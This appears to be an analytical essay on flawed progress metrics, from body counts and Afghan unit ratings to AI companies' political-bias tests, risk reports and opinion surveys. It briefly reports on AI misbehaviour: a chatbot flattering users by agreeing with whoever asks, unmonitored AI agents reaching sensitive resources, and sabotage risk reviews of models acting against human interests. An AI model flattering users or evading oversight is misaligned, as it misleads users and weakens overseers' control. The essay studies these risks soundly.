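When a change is too small to distinguish from error, a dashboard should show "trend unknown". Downes-Martin saw one that offered only "improving", "static" and "declining". The officer in charge told him, "The military does not like to admit we do not know," and said the staff picked one of the three and added a caveat. Downes-Martin doubted that anyone remembered the caveats.

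Calling opinion "static" is a claim about the world, so it needs evidence too. A staff can justify it only if every plausible value of the change is too small to matter. If a change of more than five points would matter, two district polls with a combined margin of error of 14 points could not show that opinion was static, even if their results were identical. The margin shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so cutting it from 14 points to five would take about eight times as many interviews.

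### What an average change in belief leaves out

An AI evaluator who reports only the average change in belief has the same problem as the staff with the polarised district. For example, four equally large groups might start with support for a policy at 20, 40, 60 and 80 on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Situation | Support in the four groups | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Before chatbots | 20, 40, 60, 80 | 50 |
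| Opposite shifts | 10, 30, 70, 90 | 50 |
| Loss of variety | 40, 45, 55, 60 | 50 |

Flattery and reliance on similar models, the two mechanisms that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe, could produce these patterns, but the average would not show either mechanism.

Harm to a small group is even easier to miss. If one user in a hundred moves 30 points towards a delusion and nobody else moves, the average shifts by 0.3 points, far too little for an ordinary poll to detect.

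Data on trust already show both groups and measures diverging. The communications firm Edelman (2026) finds that the gap in trust between high and low earners has more than doubled worldwide since 2012, because trust rose steadily among high earners and stagnated or lagged among low earners. *AI Trust Report 2026* (Laughlin, 2026), written for the polling company Morning Consult, finds that trust in AI is declining while its use rises. An index that averaged use and trust could stay flat through both changes.

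### An index of attitudes to AI

The Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, surveys about 1,000 people on AI in each round of its Global Dialogues. The project's *How the World Lives with AI* draws on seven rounds and groups the results into three indices. Usage covers what people do with AI and how often, Trust covers how much they rely on it compared with other institutions, and Perception covers whether they expect it to improve their lives.

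In *Introducing the Global Pulse Indicators*, Jackson explains that the usage questions concentrate on riskier uses, such as seeking personal advice or letting AI act without supervision. The trust questions adapt those of older surveys so that respondents rate chatbots alongside doctors and politicians. For the perception questions, respondents say whether they think AI will make aspects of life, such as free time and the cost of living, better or worse over the next decade. Jackson accepts that no single statistic can show whether AI is making things better or worse.

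This is a good reason to keep the three indices separate. A rise in an overall score would also not be clearly good or bad, because more use and more trust would raise it whether or not the trust was deserved. A company might welcome the rise, while Jackson worries that people trust chatbots that owe them no duty of care.

Even two measures can be hard to combine. The Collective Intelligence Project's headline is that 58% of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. But Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* reports that 58% trust their chatbot to act in their best interests, while 28% trust elected officials to do so. We can't tell from those two percentages how many people trust a chatbot but not their representatives. The share could be as low as 30%, if everyone who trusts officials also trusts a chatbot, or as high as 58%,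 if nobody trusts both. On a more direct question, 37% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their representatives. The dataset is public, so an analyst can count the people who gave each combination of answers.

Rankings depend on what else is on the list, so chatbots can lose a place without anyone changing their mind. Jackson reports that chatbots came second in trust, after family doctors. In the later index they came third, because public research institutions also ranked above them.

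After using AI, 44.5% of respondents reported feeling more certain of their beliefs and 4.8% less certain. Subtracting one from the other gives a net figure of about 40 points, but that does not show which beliefs people became more certain of. The net figure would be the same whether the country was converging on one view or splitting into two.

One respondent in seven also reported having a friend who had shown "reality-distorting experiences" from using AI. The share of people affected could be much smaller than that. If the cases were spread evenly, about 0.3% of people being affected would produce that answer if everyone had 50 friends, and about 1.5% would if everyone had ten. The question is still worth asking because any average across the whole population would hide a problem of that size.

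### How much change the index could detect

The Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* reports that, over three rounds from March to August 2025, slightly more people agreed each time that AI could make better decisions than their representatives. Even if opinion had not changed, three independent results would come out in rising order about one time in six.

*The Global Representativeness Index* (Hadfield, 2026), an internal audit by the Collective Intelligence Project, compares the Global Dialogues survey sample with the world's population across 2,699 combinations of country, sex and age group. A score of 1 means a perfect match. Global Dialogues averages 0.34, so about two-thirds of the sample would have to belong to different groups to match the world. Some of that shortfall is unavoidable, since even an ideal sample of 1,000 could reach only 0.79.

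Analysts can give more weight to people from under-represented groups, but this reduces precision. Hadfield finds that, on average, a weighted round is only as precise as a simple random sample of 189 people. That implies a margin of error of about 7 points for one round and 10 for a change between two. Without weights, the margin for a change would be between 4 and 5 points, but the result would describe the kind of people who take part, not the world. A slight increase each round is therefore a reason to report "trend unknown".

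Pooling several rounds of the same question is a better use of the data. Pooling four rounds would reduce the margin of error to about 3.6 points, provided different people answered each time. The result would be an average for the period and could not show a trend within it.

These margins cover only chance error. Global Dialogues recruits through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* compares a 2024 Prolific sample with a nationally representative American one. It finds substantial differences in attitudes, although the Prolific sample closely matched the census on age and sex.

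Hadfield recommends publishing both a survey's match with the population and its effective sample size. The World Values Survey, a much larger academic project, scores only 0.20 for population match because it covers fewer countries, but its average round has an effective sample size of 5,695 people. Which survey is better depends on what someone wants to know, so a single number is a poor summary of even a survey's quality.

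### The case for a single score

Decision-makers need summaries. Downes-Martin accepts that a commander's time is scarce and that staffs are right to protect it. Fixing a formula in advance also makes it harder to pick whichever measure looks best that month. When several questions measure the same attitude, averaging the answers can reduce random error, as averaging ratings across many hamlets did.

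Some composite scores are easy to defend. Edelman's *Trust Data Dashboard* includes a Trust Index that averages the percentages of people who trust business, government, the media and non-governmental organisations. All four figures are in the same unit, so the index can be read as the average share of the four institutions that people trust. The index might not change if trust moved from government to business, but readers could see the shift in the four separate figures, which the dashboard also includes.

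The coloured maps had no such meaning, and they probably saved less time than they appeared to. Downes-Martin points out that a commander would ask why a district had changed colour, or why it had not after months of effort. Staffs had to write an explanation in either case.

A short summary can give counts instead of an average. "Of 40 districts, six improved, three declined and 31 are unknown" fits on a slide and requires no arithmetic on ranks. Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index report* (2026) similarly reports how many people agree with each of several statements, including that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks and that they make the respondent nervous. Many people may well agree with both, and averaging their answers would make them look indifferent.

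For AI influence, evaluators could publish the share of people who moved in each direction, the spread of opinion before and after, and the margin of error for each change. They need to question the same people twice to see how individuals moved, and the Collective Intelligence Project planned to add such panels in 2026. They also need to recruit extra people from any small group they are worried about, since a sample of 1,000 will include only about ten people from a group that makes up 1% of the population.

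## Progress reports written by those being judged

The staffs who coloured district maps in Afghanistan worked for the commanders whose campaigns the maps described. People who report on their own work can make it look better than it is in three ways. Gaming means improving a metric without improving what it stands for. Redefinition means changing what the metric counts, so that the total improves even though every entry is accurate. Optimism bias is a tendency to read uncertain evidence as progress, and people with this bias report what they believe. Auditors might catch a padded total, but they would find nothing false in a redefined category or a sincere opinion.

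### Body counts in Vietnam

Body counts are the best-known example of gaming. Askonas (2017), in *A Vicious Entanglement, Part V*, traces the problem to how the army managed officers' careers. An officer usually held a field command for six or twelve months, too short to rebuild a district or win support for its government. His own men counted the enemy dead, and that count was the one measure he could reliably raise before his superiors evaluated him.

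An officer judged by his body count could pad the report by counting bodies twice, or send his men on unnecessary missions and kill more people. In Operation Speedy Express, a division under Major General Julian Ewell reported 10,899 enemy dead but captured only 748 weapons, about one for every 15 dead. Surviving fighters may have carried off some rifles, but a ratio that high suggests the division invented many of the deaths or killed many unarmed people. Officials in charge of pacification were furious and said the operation had undone years of work, but the army promoted Ewell.

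*Performance Measurement in Military Operations* (Blanken and Lepore, 2012) cites a worse case. General William Westmoreland, who commanded American forces in Vietnam, commended a brigade for the 128 enemy fighters it claimed to have killed at My Lai, though the dead were civilians.

It is less clear that padded reports misled Westmoreland's headquarters. Based on what historians now know of North Vietnamese losses, Askonas argues that the totals were off by no more than 15 or 20%. Artillery and bombing accounted for the largest share of the count, and assessors were more careful with those figures than infantry patrols were with theirs. The headquarters also collected more than 180 other measures. Askonas thinks its serious mistake was underestimating how many losses the enemy would accept and how far the enemy could limit them by avoiding battle.

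An error of 20% could still matter a great deal to anyone looking for the crossover point, when enemy losses would exceed replacements. Suppose the enemy could replace 100,000 fighters a year and the headquarters counted 110,000 dead. If the count was 20% too high, about 92,000 had died and the enemy force was still growing.

People who report on their own progress do not always manipulate the numbers. Pool and colleagues found no evidence that advisers inflated hamlet grades to help their careers.

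### The 1967 dispute over enemy strength

The crossover point also depended on how many enemies there were. In 1967 the CIA and Westmoreland's headquarters argued over that number while drafting a joint intelligence estimate. The headquarters put it at about 300,000. Sam Adams, a CIA analyst who worked from captured documents, thought it could be half a million or more.

Much of the difference came from part-time village militia. The military argued that these were mostly poorly armed villagers, including women, teenagers and old men, and that counting them with soldiers would mislead people. Adams replied that they laid mines and booby traps, which caused many American casualties. Both positions were reasonable, but officers also worried about publicity. Westmoreland's deputy, Creighton Abrams, warned in a cable that August that the press would draw a gloomy conclusion from a higher total.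 The CIA gave way in September, and the final estimate left the militia out.

A CBS documentary later accused the command of conspiring to hide the enemy's true strength. Westmoreland sued for libel but dropped the case in 1985 before the jury decided it, so the trial did not settle whether officers had acted in bad faith.

Whatever the motive, the definition distorted the enemy's loss rate when analysts combined it with the body count. The count of enemy strength excluded militiamen, but the count of enemy killed could easily include them. If 60,000 people died from a force of 300,000 that included 100,000 militia, the enemy lost 20% of its strength. Leaving the militia out of the force but not out of the dead would raise the apparent loss to 30%.

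### How Afghan units became "independent"

A clearer case of redefinition comes from the programme to build up Afghanistan's army and police. In early 2011 none of the army's 134 battalions had reached the top rating, "independent", and in March a congressman asked General Petraeus what progress he could expect over the next six months. Young's *Foreign Assistance Lessons from Afghanistan* reports that the American military renamed the top category "independent with advisers" in August, and that 12 army battalions had reached it by February 2012.

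The Pentagon told Congress that the number of police units with the new rating had risen from 0 in August 2011 to 39 in January 2012. The zero is a poor baseline because the military had only introduced the category that August. To measure improvement, the military would have needed to count how many units already met the new standard in August.

Young, who works for the US government's inspector general for Afghan reconstruction (SIGAR), calls the change a gimmick. A more charitable reading is that a category no unit can reach does not help tell units apart, and a commander planning a withdrawal needs to know which ones can manage with only a few advisers. But the military could have added a category for those units and kept "independent" above it. It could also have rated the same units under both definitions for a few months to show how much of the rise came from the new wording.

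The pattern over several years makes the charitable reading harder to accept. Between 2010 and 2014 the Pentagon went through seven systems for rating Afghan forces, and after the seventh it began to classify the results. Young draws on more than 1,200 interviews by SIGAR's staff. He describes senior officials passing demands for progress down to new trainers, who could not make Afghan units improve any faster but could change how they measured improvement.

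### Officers who must lead and assess

Officers can write overly optimistic assessments even without pressure from above. Downes-Martin writes in the *Naval War College Review* that officers, as leaders, have to persuade soldiers, politicians and civilians that a plan can succeed despite the risks. As analysts, they also have to look for everything that could go wrong and for evidence against their own conclusions. He saw officers in Afghanistan carry their confidence as leaders into their assessments, even though commanders and staffs worked hard to avoid it.

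Armed Forces Journal's *Spin machine* similarly argues that the military wants so badly to succeed that it sees success where there may be little or none. Real achievements can have the same effect. An article in War on the Rocks about the US Special Operations Command argues that praise for tactical successes unintentionally kept its leaders from asking whether the strategy was working.

These are observers' judgements, and an observer cannot easily tell whether officers believe their own optimistic reports. Officers who prepare such reports every week may well come to believe them. Downes-Martin also noticed an institutional drive for "good-news stories", partly to answer bad press and partly to meet political timetables. Larsen, in *Substitute for Victory*, argues that politicians used wartime measures to show progress to the media and the public, while military commands used them to keep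 politicians from interfering.

Downes-Martin thought it almost impossible for one person to strike the right balance. He recommended that organisations appoint devil's advocates to identify all the ways a plan could fail. This sensibly counters shared optimism, but a devil's advocate who works from the same inflated figures as everyone else could still miss the problem.

### Do reports improve over a commander's tour?

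If self-assessment is biased, each commander might find a bad situation on arrival and report success on departure. There is good evidence of steady optimism. According to an article in War on the Rocks, successive American commanders declared solid progress in Afghanistan for nearly 18 years. By the time General Mick Nicholson gave an upbeat farewell in 2018, a military news site was calling such statements a tradition.

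There is much less evidence that reports improved within each tour. In the 1968 study of hamlet ratings, longer-serving advisers were more likely than new ones to give ratings well above those of the outside analysts. But if time in the post made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about 13% of the time. The longer-serving advisers may also have given higher ratings because they knew more.

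A better test would compare the first and last reports of many commanders with an independent measure from the same months, and check whether ratings fell when a new commander arrived. If ten commanders in a row each report that a district rose one step on a five-step scale, some of the reports must be wrong, unless the district repeatedly slipped back between tours.

### A model of metrics that inform and motivate

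Blanken and Lepore use a principal-agent model to explain how rational leaders could choose a bad metric and then believe the good news it produced. Economists commonly use such models to study how one party acts on another's behalf. Here, the principal is the political and military leadership in Washington, and the agent is the force in the field.

The campaign's real success, *v*, depends on what the agent does and on conditions such as the enemy's strength. The agent knows the conditions before it acts. The principal can observe only a metric, *p*, which also depends on the action and the conditions. The war ends only when the principal is certain that success has reached a set level.

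Blanken and Lepore assume that soldiers always make full use of their resources, whereas economists usually worry that agents will be lazy. The only question is what soldiers use those resources for. One type of agent pursues real success whatever the metric, and the other maximises the metric. Blanken and Lepore think the first type describes the Second World War, when conscripts went home once the war was won, and the second describes Vietnam, where soldiers went home after a year regardless of the result and career officers wanted medals and promotions. The principal does not know which type it has, and believes with probability μ that the agent is pursuing success.

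In a small example from Blanken and Lepore, the enemy is weak or strong, and the army attacks directly or indirectly. The war ends if the principal is sure that success is at least 10, and only a direct attack on a weak enemy reaches that level.

| Enemy | Attack | Real success | Metric 1 | Metric 2 | Metric 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Direct | 20 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Weak | Indirect | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
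| Strong | Direct | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Strong | Indirect | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the army cares only about the metric, Metric 1 leads it to choose the right attack in both situations. But the reading is then always 1, so the principal cannot tell a success of 20 from a success of 5, and the war continues even after the army has won it.

Under metric 2, the army always chooses the wrong attack. It attacks a weak enemy indirectly, which gives a reading of 1, and a strong enemy directly, which gives a reading of 2. A principal who understands this can tell from the reading exactly what happened, but the war still never ends.

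Metric 3 is a compromise. It rewards the army for attacking a weak enemy directly, and the principal learns from the resulting score of 2 that the war is won. Against a strong enemy, the army scores 1 whatever it does, so it may choose badly, and the principal can't tell whether it has.

Metric 2 can also produce false optimism. Suppose the enemy is weak and the army, chasing the metric, attacks indirectly. The reading is 1 and real success is 0. The principal thinks a weak and a strong enemy are equally likely, and that there is a one-half chance the army is pursuing success. An army pursuing success would produce a 1 only by attacking a strong enemy indirectly, for a success of 5. The two explanations are equally likely, so the principal expects a success of 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 0 = 2.5. If the principal instead assigns probability μ to the army pursuing success, it expects 5μ, so its error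 grows with its trust in the army.

Blanken and Lepore prove a more general result for metrics that meet certain conditions. The main condition is that, for any given action, circumstances that raise the metric also raise real success. Metric 2 does not meet it, so the example only illustrates the mechanism. The intuition behind the proof is that an army that was not trying to maximise the body count would report a high one only if the war were going very well. A leadership that thinks it may have such an army will therefore take a high count as better news than it is.

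They also show that misplaced trust leads to a poor choice of metric. The principal decides how much to invest in the metric's information, *x*, and in its incentives, *y*. Its expected payoff is

*U*(*x*, *y*) = μ[*V*₀ − Φ₀(*x*)] + (1 − μ)[*V*₁(*y*) − Φ₁(*x*, *y*)] − *C*(*x* + *y*).

*V* is the success expected now, Φ is the expected future cost of continuing the war, and *C* is the cost of the metric. The subscript is 0 if the army pursues success and 1 if it pursues the metric. Incentives bring a benefit only in the second bracket, which has a weight of 1 − μ. If the army is pursuing the metric but the principal believes otherwise, the principal will spend too little on incentives. It will also spend too much on information, because each extra unit of *x* or *y* costs more as the total grows, so spending less on incentives lowers the cost of adding information. Bad incentives then prolong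 the war, and false optimism gives the leadership less reason to change the metric.

This is a useful explanation of how intelligent people could be misled without anyone lying, but the evidence that it describes Vietnam is limited. Blanken and Lepore picked two wars to illustrate the model and did not test it on others. They treat the army as a single agent and assume that it reports the metric honestly, so the model does not cover padded body counts. They also hold μ fixed, although real leaders could become suspicious. In the example they would have reason to, because a reading of 2 under metric 2 could come only from an army that was chasing the metric. And if Askonas is right, much of the optimism of 1967 came from misjudging the enemy's willingness to accept losses, which has little to do with the American army's incentives.

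### Goodhart's law

Askonas attributes the body count's failure to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. He argues that the count would have remained useful if headquarters had been able to count bodies in secret.

The example above suggests that the law combines two separate problems, poor information and bad incentives. Metric 2 remains perfectly informative for a principal who knows the army is chasing it, but chasing it ruins the campaign. Metric 1 is an excellent target but a poor source of information. Keeping a measure secret preserves its information by preventing it from influencing behaviour. Blanken and Lepore instead recommend looking for measures that respond to the agent's choices in the same way as the real goal does.

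A target can mislead even when everyone behaves honestly. SIGAR's *The Risk of Doing the Wrong Thing Perfectly* (2021) examines how American agencies monitored reconstruction contracts in Afghanistan. A project that delivered what its contract specified and met its indicators generally counted as a success, whether or not it advanced any broader goal.

### AI companies' tests of political bias

AI companies also choose how to measure their own work, do the measuring and publish the results. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions, covering 100 topics with five political slants each. One of OpenAI's own models, GPT-5 thinking, scores every answer from 0 to 1, checking for personal opinions, one-sided coverage, language that inflames the user's position, dismissal of the user's view and unjustified refusals. OpenAI reports that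 its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors.

OpenAI avoided the mistake made with the Afghan ratings by running its older models through the same test. The results still call for caution, partly because the grader is one of the models that came out best. OpenAI also says that it built the evaluation to train models as well as test them. Such training is a good way to reduce the five kinds of bias it lists, but a model could improve on those and remain biased in other ways. The test left out answers that rely on web search, and the detailed evaluation covered only American English.

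OpenAI also applied its method to a sample of real traffic and estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That total includes recipes, code and everything else people ask for. If one response in 100 concerned politics, 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones, or 10% if only one in 1,000 did. OpenAI acknowledges that the low rate partly reflects how rarely people ask politically slanted questions. The rate among political answers is more useful for studying influence on voters.

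Users judge the models quite differently. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes research by Andrew Hall and two colleagues in which users overwhelmingly perceived a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models. This is compatible with OpenAI's figure, since a grader with a rubric and a reader with political views are judging different things. Hall suggests that companies could adjust their models in response to users' perceptions. This would give users a say in what counts as neutral, but it would also make perceived neutrality a target, which a chatbot might meet by agreeing with whoever was asking.

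Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that Anthropic checked its own grader, Claude, by having a competitor's model, GPT-5, regrade a sample of 250 prompts. Their grades differed most for Llama 4, a model from Meta. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed even though one of them sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. The check was worthwhile because it showed that the two graders were applying different definitions of even-handedness.

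### What company reports leave out

All these tests are measures of performance, because they examine what the chatbot wrote. A wellbeing test built the same way could check whether a chatbot encouraged a lonely user to call a friend, but not whether the user was any less lonely a month later. Satisfaction scores and return visits would be worse, since a user who had become dependent on the chatbot might score highly on both.

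*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) is the widest survey of company reporting. It covers 186 reports that developers published when releasing models and 248 sources that appeared after release, most of them by outsiders. The seven subjects included bias, privacy, environmental impact and the labour of content moderators. Developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial, and their reporting on bias and environmental impact was declining. Outside evaluators covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and more rigorously.

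Even this survey does not cover diffuse influence. Reuel and colleagues excluded effects on trust, inequality and the concentration of authority because these depend on how people use a model after its release. This limit was reasonable, but it lets a company report fully on all seven subjects without examining whether its product had changed anyone's beliefs. The list includes wellbeing only for the workers who prepare data and moderate content.

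Reuel and colleagues also interviewed developers, who seem to neglect social-impact disclosures more than game them. The developers said they gave these disclosures low priority unless they helped sell the product or met a legal requirement.

### The companies' case

The companies have a good argument for doing some of this work themselves. Only OpenAI can readily draw a representative sample of ChatGPT's traffic, and Reuel and colleagues agree that only developers can report authoritatively on matters such as where their data came from. Researchers have limited access to company data, so without company reports the public would often know less.

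Companies have also published findings that reflect badly on them. OpenAI reports that its models show moderate bias on emotionally charged questions, and that strongly worded liberal questions reduce their objectivity most. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models, those that pursue aims their developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report: August 2026*, a commentary on the company's report, discusses its disclosures that Anthropic had trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour and had let unmonitored AI agents reach sensitive resources. Mowshowitz credits the company with voluntarily disclosing alarming findings, presuming it is not omitting the worst.

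That presumption is the weak point in the companies' case. An unflattering disclosure is some evidence of candour, because a company that cared only about its image would have kept quiet. But it can't show that the company published everything, since the company may have withheld worse news. Timing also matters, as OpenAI published the worst scores in its report, which belong to older models, while announcing that newer ones had improved.

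### Outside review of company claims

Testing the presumption requires letting an outsider see what the company withheld. Anthropic has done this for catastrophic risks. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk from the company's models acting against human interests was very low but not negligible. Anthropic published it alongside an internal review and an independent one by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

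*Making sense of the misalignment risk model* lists the three subjects of Anthropic's August 2026 report as misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research and development, and chemical and biological weapons. These reports concern different risks from diffuse influence, but their review process is still the best available example of what happens when outsiders check a company's account of itself.

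METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined Anthropic's February 2026 argument that the risk from its models automating research was very low. METR saw non-public material and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR (2026) then published an updated review alongside the original because it expected Anthropic to change the public report.

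The evidence a company withholds may or may not be less favourable than what it publishes. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where noted, redactions hid nothing important to its conclusions. Readers of a company's report cannot know whether the withheld evidence is less favourable unless a reviewer with access to it tells them.

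A reviewer still depends largely on what the company chose to measure. This would be a serious problem for a review of social effects, because a reviewer could check every one of OpenAI's political-bias scores without learning whether ChatGPT had changed its users' politics.

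## Opinion surveys

An assessor who distrusts reports from commanders or companies can ask the population directly. American officials began monthly surveys in rural Vietnam in 1970, and NATO later paid for regular polls in Afghanistan. In both wars, respondents had good reasons to hide their opinions, and interviewers struggled to reach the places that mattered most.

### Polling in Vietnam

Between November 1966 and February 1967, the broadcaster CBS had pollsters interview 1,413 South Vietnamese, all in secure areas, without telling the American or South Vietnamese government. *A Systems Analysis View of the Vietnam War 1965-1972* (Thayer, 1975) reprints the Pentagon's summary of the results. Asked for their first wish for the country, 81% said peace and 4% said victory. Almost everyone answered that question, but 30% gave no opinion on what American forces should do in the South, which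 was a harder question and a riskier one to answer in front of a stranger.

From January 1970, the Pacification Attitude Analysis System produced monthly figures on what villagers thought, which the Hamlet Evaluation System had left out. The American pacification staff and the South Vietnamese government developed it together. Teams of three Vietnamese interviewers went to assigned hamlets in 30 to 33 provinces. They memorised the questions, worked them into a conversation, and coded the replies into fixed categories immediately afterwards. They used various cover stories to avoid looking like government agents. The teams spoke to about 3,000 people a month and usually asked each person about only one of three subjects: security, politics or development.

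| Answer, 1970 | First quarter | Last quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Security is better than last month | 43% | 50% |
| Security is worse than last month | 12% | 6% |
| The Popular Forces (local militia) are effective | 49% | 74% |
| The National Police are ineffective | 62% | 64% |
| Money or prices are the most severe problem | 47% | 64% |
| The war will end in a Viet Cong victory | 0.1% | 0% |

Some of the survey data looks credible. Respondents were willing to criticise the police, and when interviewers asked in August who would win the Senate election, the answers put the three winning tickets in the right order.

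The last row is harder to believe. Perhaps almost nobody in the countryside expected the communists to win, but villagers who did may have avoided saying so to an inquisitive stranger. The Pentagon's own analysts thought that respondents often connected the interviewers with the government. Many villagers also had reason to be careful about what they told anyone, since 59% of respondents in October said that Viet Cong personnel could enter their hamlet at night.

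The analysts also checked the survey answers against events. They found 37 hamlets where interviews had taken place before and after a terrorist incident, and expected people to feel less secure afterwards. Instead, 47% said security was better and 41% said it was worse. Soldiers may have moved in after the attack, or "better" may have been the safer answer to give. The analysts declined to generalise about what made people feel secure.

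The sample was also unrepresentative, and its make-up changed. Hamlets with a middling C grade supplied 51% of respondents in January 1970, although they held only 26% of the rural population. By October their share of the sample had fallen to 37%. If 35% of people in C hamlets and 50% of people in better ones always said that security had improved, moving 15% of the sample from C hamlets to better ones would raise the total by about two points without anyone changing their opinion. The change in the sample could therefore account for some of the reported seven-point rise, but probably not all of it.

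Interviewers had more trouble reaching people when the war intensified. During North Vietnam's offensive in the spring of 1972, they interviewed people mainly in hamlets rated A or B, the safest grades. Only 24% of respondents said security was worse than the month before, which Thayer's collection records as a "slight" general decline. The people most affected by the offensive were presumably in the places the interviewers had stopped visiting.

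### Polling in Afghanistan

Several organisations polled Afghans at the same time. NATO's command ran a quarterly survey, the Afghanistan Nationwide Quarterly Assessment Report, and the Asia Foundation, a non-profit development organisation, ran a yearly one. A group of American, British and German news organisations paid for another. *Where Things Stand* (Langer, 2010) describes the last round of that poll, in which a Kabul-based polling firm interviewed 1,691 adults in person.

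*Innovation in Operations Assessment*, a NATO collection edited by Williams, Bexfield and colleagues, includes a chapter on these polls by Katherine Banko, a Canadian defence scientist. She reports that interviewers often worked only around midday, when the roads were least dangerous. Some hid from insurgents or hired local people to protect them, and carrying a briefcase of completed questionnaires could get an interviewer killed. When teams couldn't reach a village, they sometimes abandoned the sampling plan and questioned whichever passers-by would talk to them.

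Pollsters reported that they had replaced some villages, but a replacement is unlikely to be equivalent. If insurgents control the village on the list, the interviewer will go to one they don't control, and the poll will overstate support for the government. The bias also grows as the Taliban take more districts, because the remaining sample becomes friendlier to the government. Measured support could therefore hold steady while real support falls.

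Even where interviewers gained access, they rarely spoke to respondents in private. According to Banko, anywhere from two to 15 people were present at an interview, usually including relatives. In the Asia Foundation's 2012 survey, more than half of respondents said early in the interview that they would feel uncomfortable criticising the government in public. Later in the same interview, which was itself more or less public, 80% said the government was doing a good or very good job. Some of them doubtless meant it, but the survey can't show how many.

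People could also protect themselves by not answering. Non-response was high on questions about girls' school attendance, support for insurgents and whether foreign troops treated people with respect. A high refusal rate would at least have been a useful warning, but contractors combined "refused to answer" with "don't know" before delivering the data.

When respondents may hide their own views, interviewers can ask about other people instead. In early rounds of a survey in Kandahar province, few respondents said they supported the Taliban. When asked about others in their community, more than 70% said the Taliban had support there. The contrast strongly suggests that people were hiding something, but 70% is not an estimate of how many supported the Taliban. If one household in five in a village supported the Taliban, everyone there could truthfully say that the Taliban had support.

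### Fabricated interviews

An interviewer who doesn't want to risk the journey can sit somewhere safe and invent the answers. Afghan survey firms called this "curb-squatting". Supervisors usually guard against it by watching some interviews and revisiting a sample of the households.

Analysts can also look for fabricated interviews in the data, since someone who invents dozens of long interviews may be tempted to copy answers. Noble Kuriakose and Michael Robbins compared every interview in a survey with every other to find each one's closest match. They treated a match on more than 85% of the questions as a sign of likely fabrication. According to a post on the economist Chris Blattman's blog, they applied this test to 1,008 national surveys with more than 1.2 million observations, collected over 35 years, including well-regarded projects such as Afrobarometer and the Pew Global Attitudes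 surveys. Good Authority's *Can you trust international surveys* quotes their main finding, that in nearly one in five of the surveys, at least 5% of interviews were duplicates or near-duplicates.

How worrying this is depends on how often honest people's answers match by chance. In a simplified example, 1,000 people answer 75 questions, and the answers to different questions are unrelated. An interview must share at least 64 answers with another to be suspicious.

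| Chance that two people agree on any one question | Honest respondents who would look like duplicates |
|---|---|
| 50% | Almost none |
| 60% | About 0.2% |
| 70% | About 80% |

A fixed threshold can therefore work very well in one survey and be useless in another. Accidental matches are rare when questions have many possible answers, and common when most questions are yes-or-no and most people in the country give the same answers. The survey in the last row would fail the 5% test by a wide margin even though none of its interviews were invented.

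*Can you trust international surveys* (2016), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, took the finding seriously but criticized Kuriakose and Robbins for not naming the suspect surveys, so readers couldn't tell whether the other 80% were basically sound. Simmons, Mercer and colleagues, writing for the Pew Research Center, accept that fabrication is an old problem but say nobody knows how common it is or how much it distorts results.

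The method is better for deciding where to look. Robbins, who directs the Arab Barometer survey, reports in Good Authority that his project used it to find a small set of fabricated interviews in one country. He also describes a duplication problem in another dataset that turned out to be an easily corrected mistake. He has an interest in his own tool, but in both cases someone followed up the flag and found a real fault.

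How much fabricated interviews distort a survey's results depends on what they contain. If 5% of interviews are copies of randomly chosen real ones, the percentages barely change, although the survey is less precise than one with the same number of real interviews. If an interviewer instead invents 5% of the interviews and always records the safe answer, the share giving that answer rises from a true 40% to 0.95 × 40 + 0.05 × 100 = 43%.

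### List experiments

A better-designed question can partly protect people who answer honestly. In a list experiment, the interviewer reads out a list and asks how many items the respondent supports, without asking which.

Suppose researchers randomly divide 2,000 villagers into two equal groups. The control group hears three names: the council of elders, a radio station and the provincial governor. The treatment group hears the same three plus the Taliban. On average, the control group supports 1.8 names and the treatment group 2.1. Because the groups were chosen at random, both should support the first three names equally. The extra 0.3 must come from the fourth, so an estimated 30% support the Taliban. Each villager gives only a number, so nobody, including the interviewer, can tell whether a man who answered "two" supports the Taliban.

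This works only if adding the Taliban doesn't change how people count the other names, and if they count honestly. The protection also fails at the ends of the scale. A man who supports all four has to answer "four", which reveals that he supports the Taliban, so he may say "three". Where people are afraid to admit that they don't support the Taliban, "zero" is just as dangerous. Researchers try to choose control items so that hardly anyone would accept all of them or reject all of them.

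A list experiment is less precise than a direct question because the answers about the other names add noise. If the counts have a standard deviation of 1, the margin of error on the 30% is about 9 points. A direct question to the same 2,000 people would have a margin of 2 points. A list experiment would need about 19 times as many interviews to match that.

A list experiment can still be the better method when people are afraid to answer truthfully. If 30% of people support the Taliban but fear leads two-thirds of them to deny it, a direct question will put support at 10%, with a small margin of error. More interviews will shrink that margin without correcting the estimate. Where people have little to hide, a list experiment needlessly discards information.

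### Endorsement experiments in the Taliban's heartland

An endorsement experiment is even more indirect, because it never asks people what they think of the armed group. Researchers describe a policy and ask whether people agree with it. Some respondents, chosen at random, hear only the policy, while others hear that a particular side proposed it. If the endorsement raises agreement, respondents presumably think well of the endorser.

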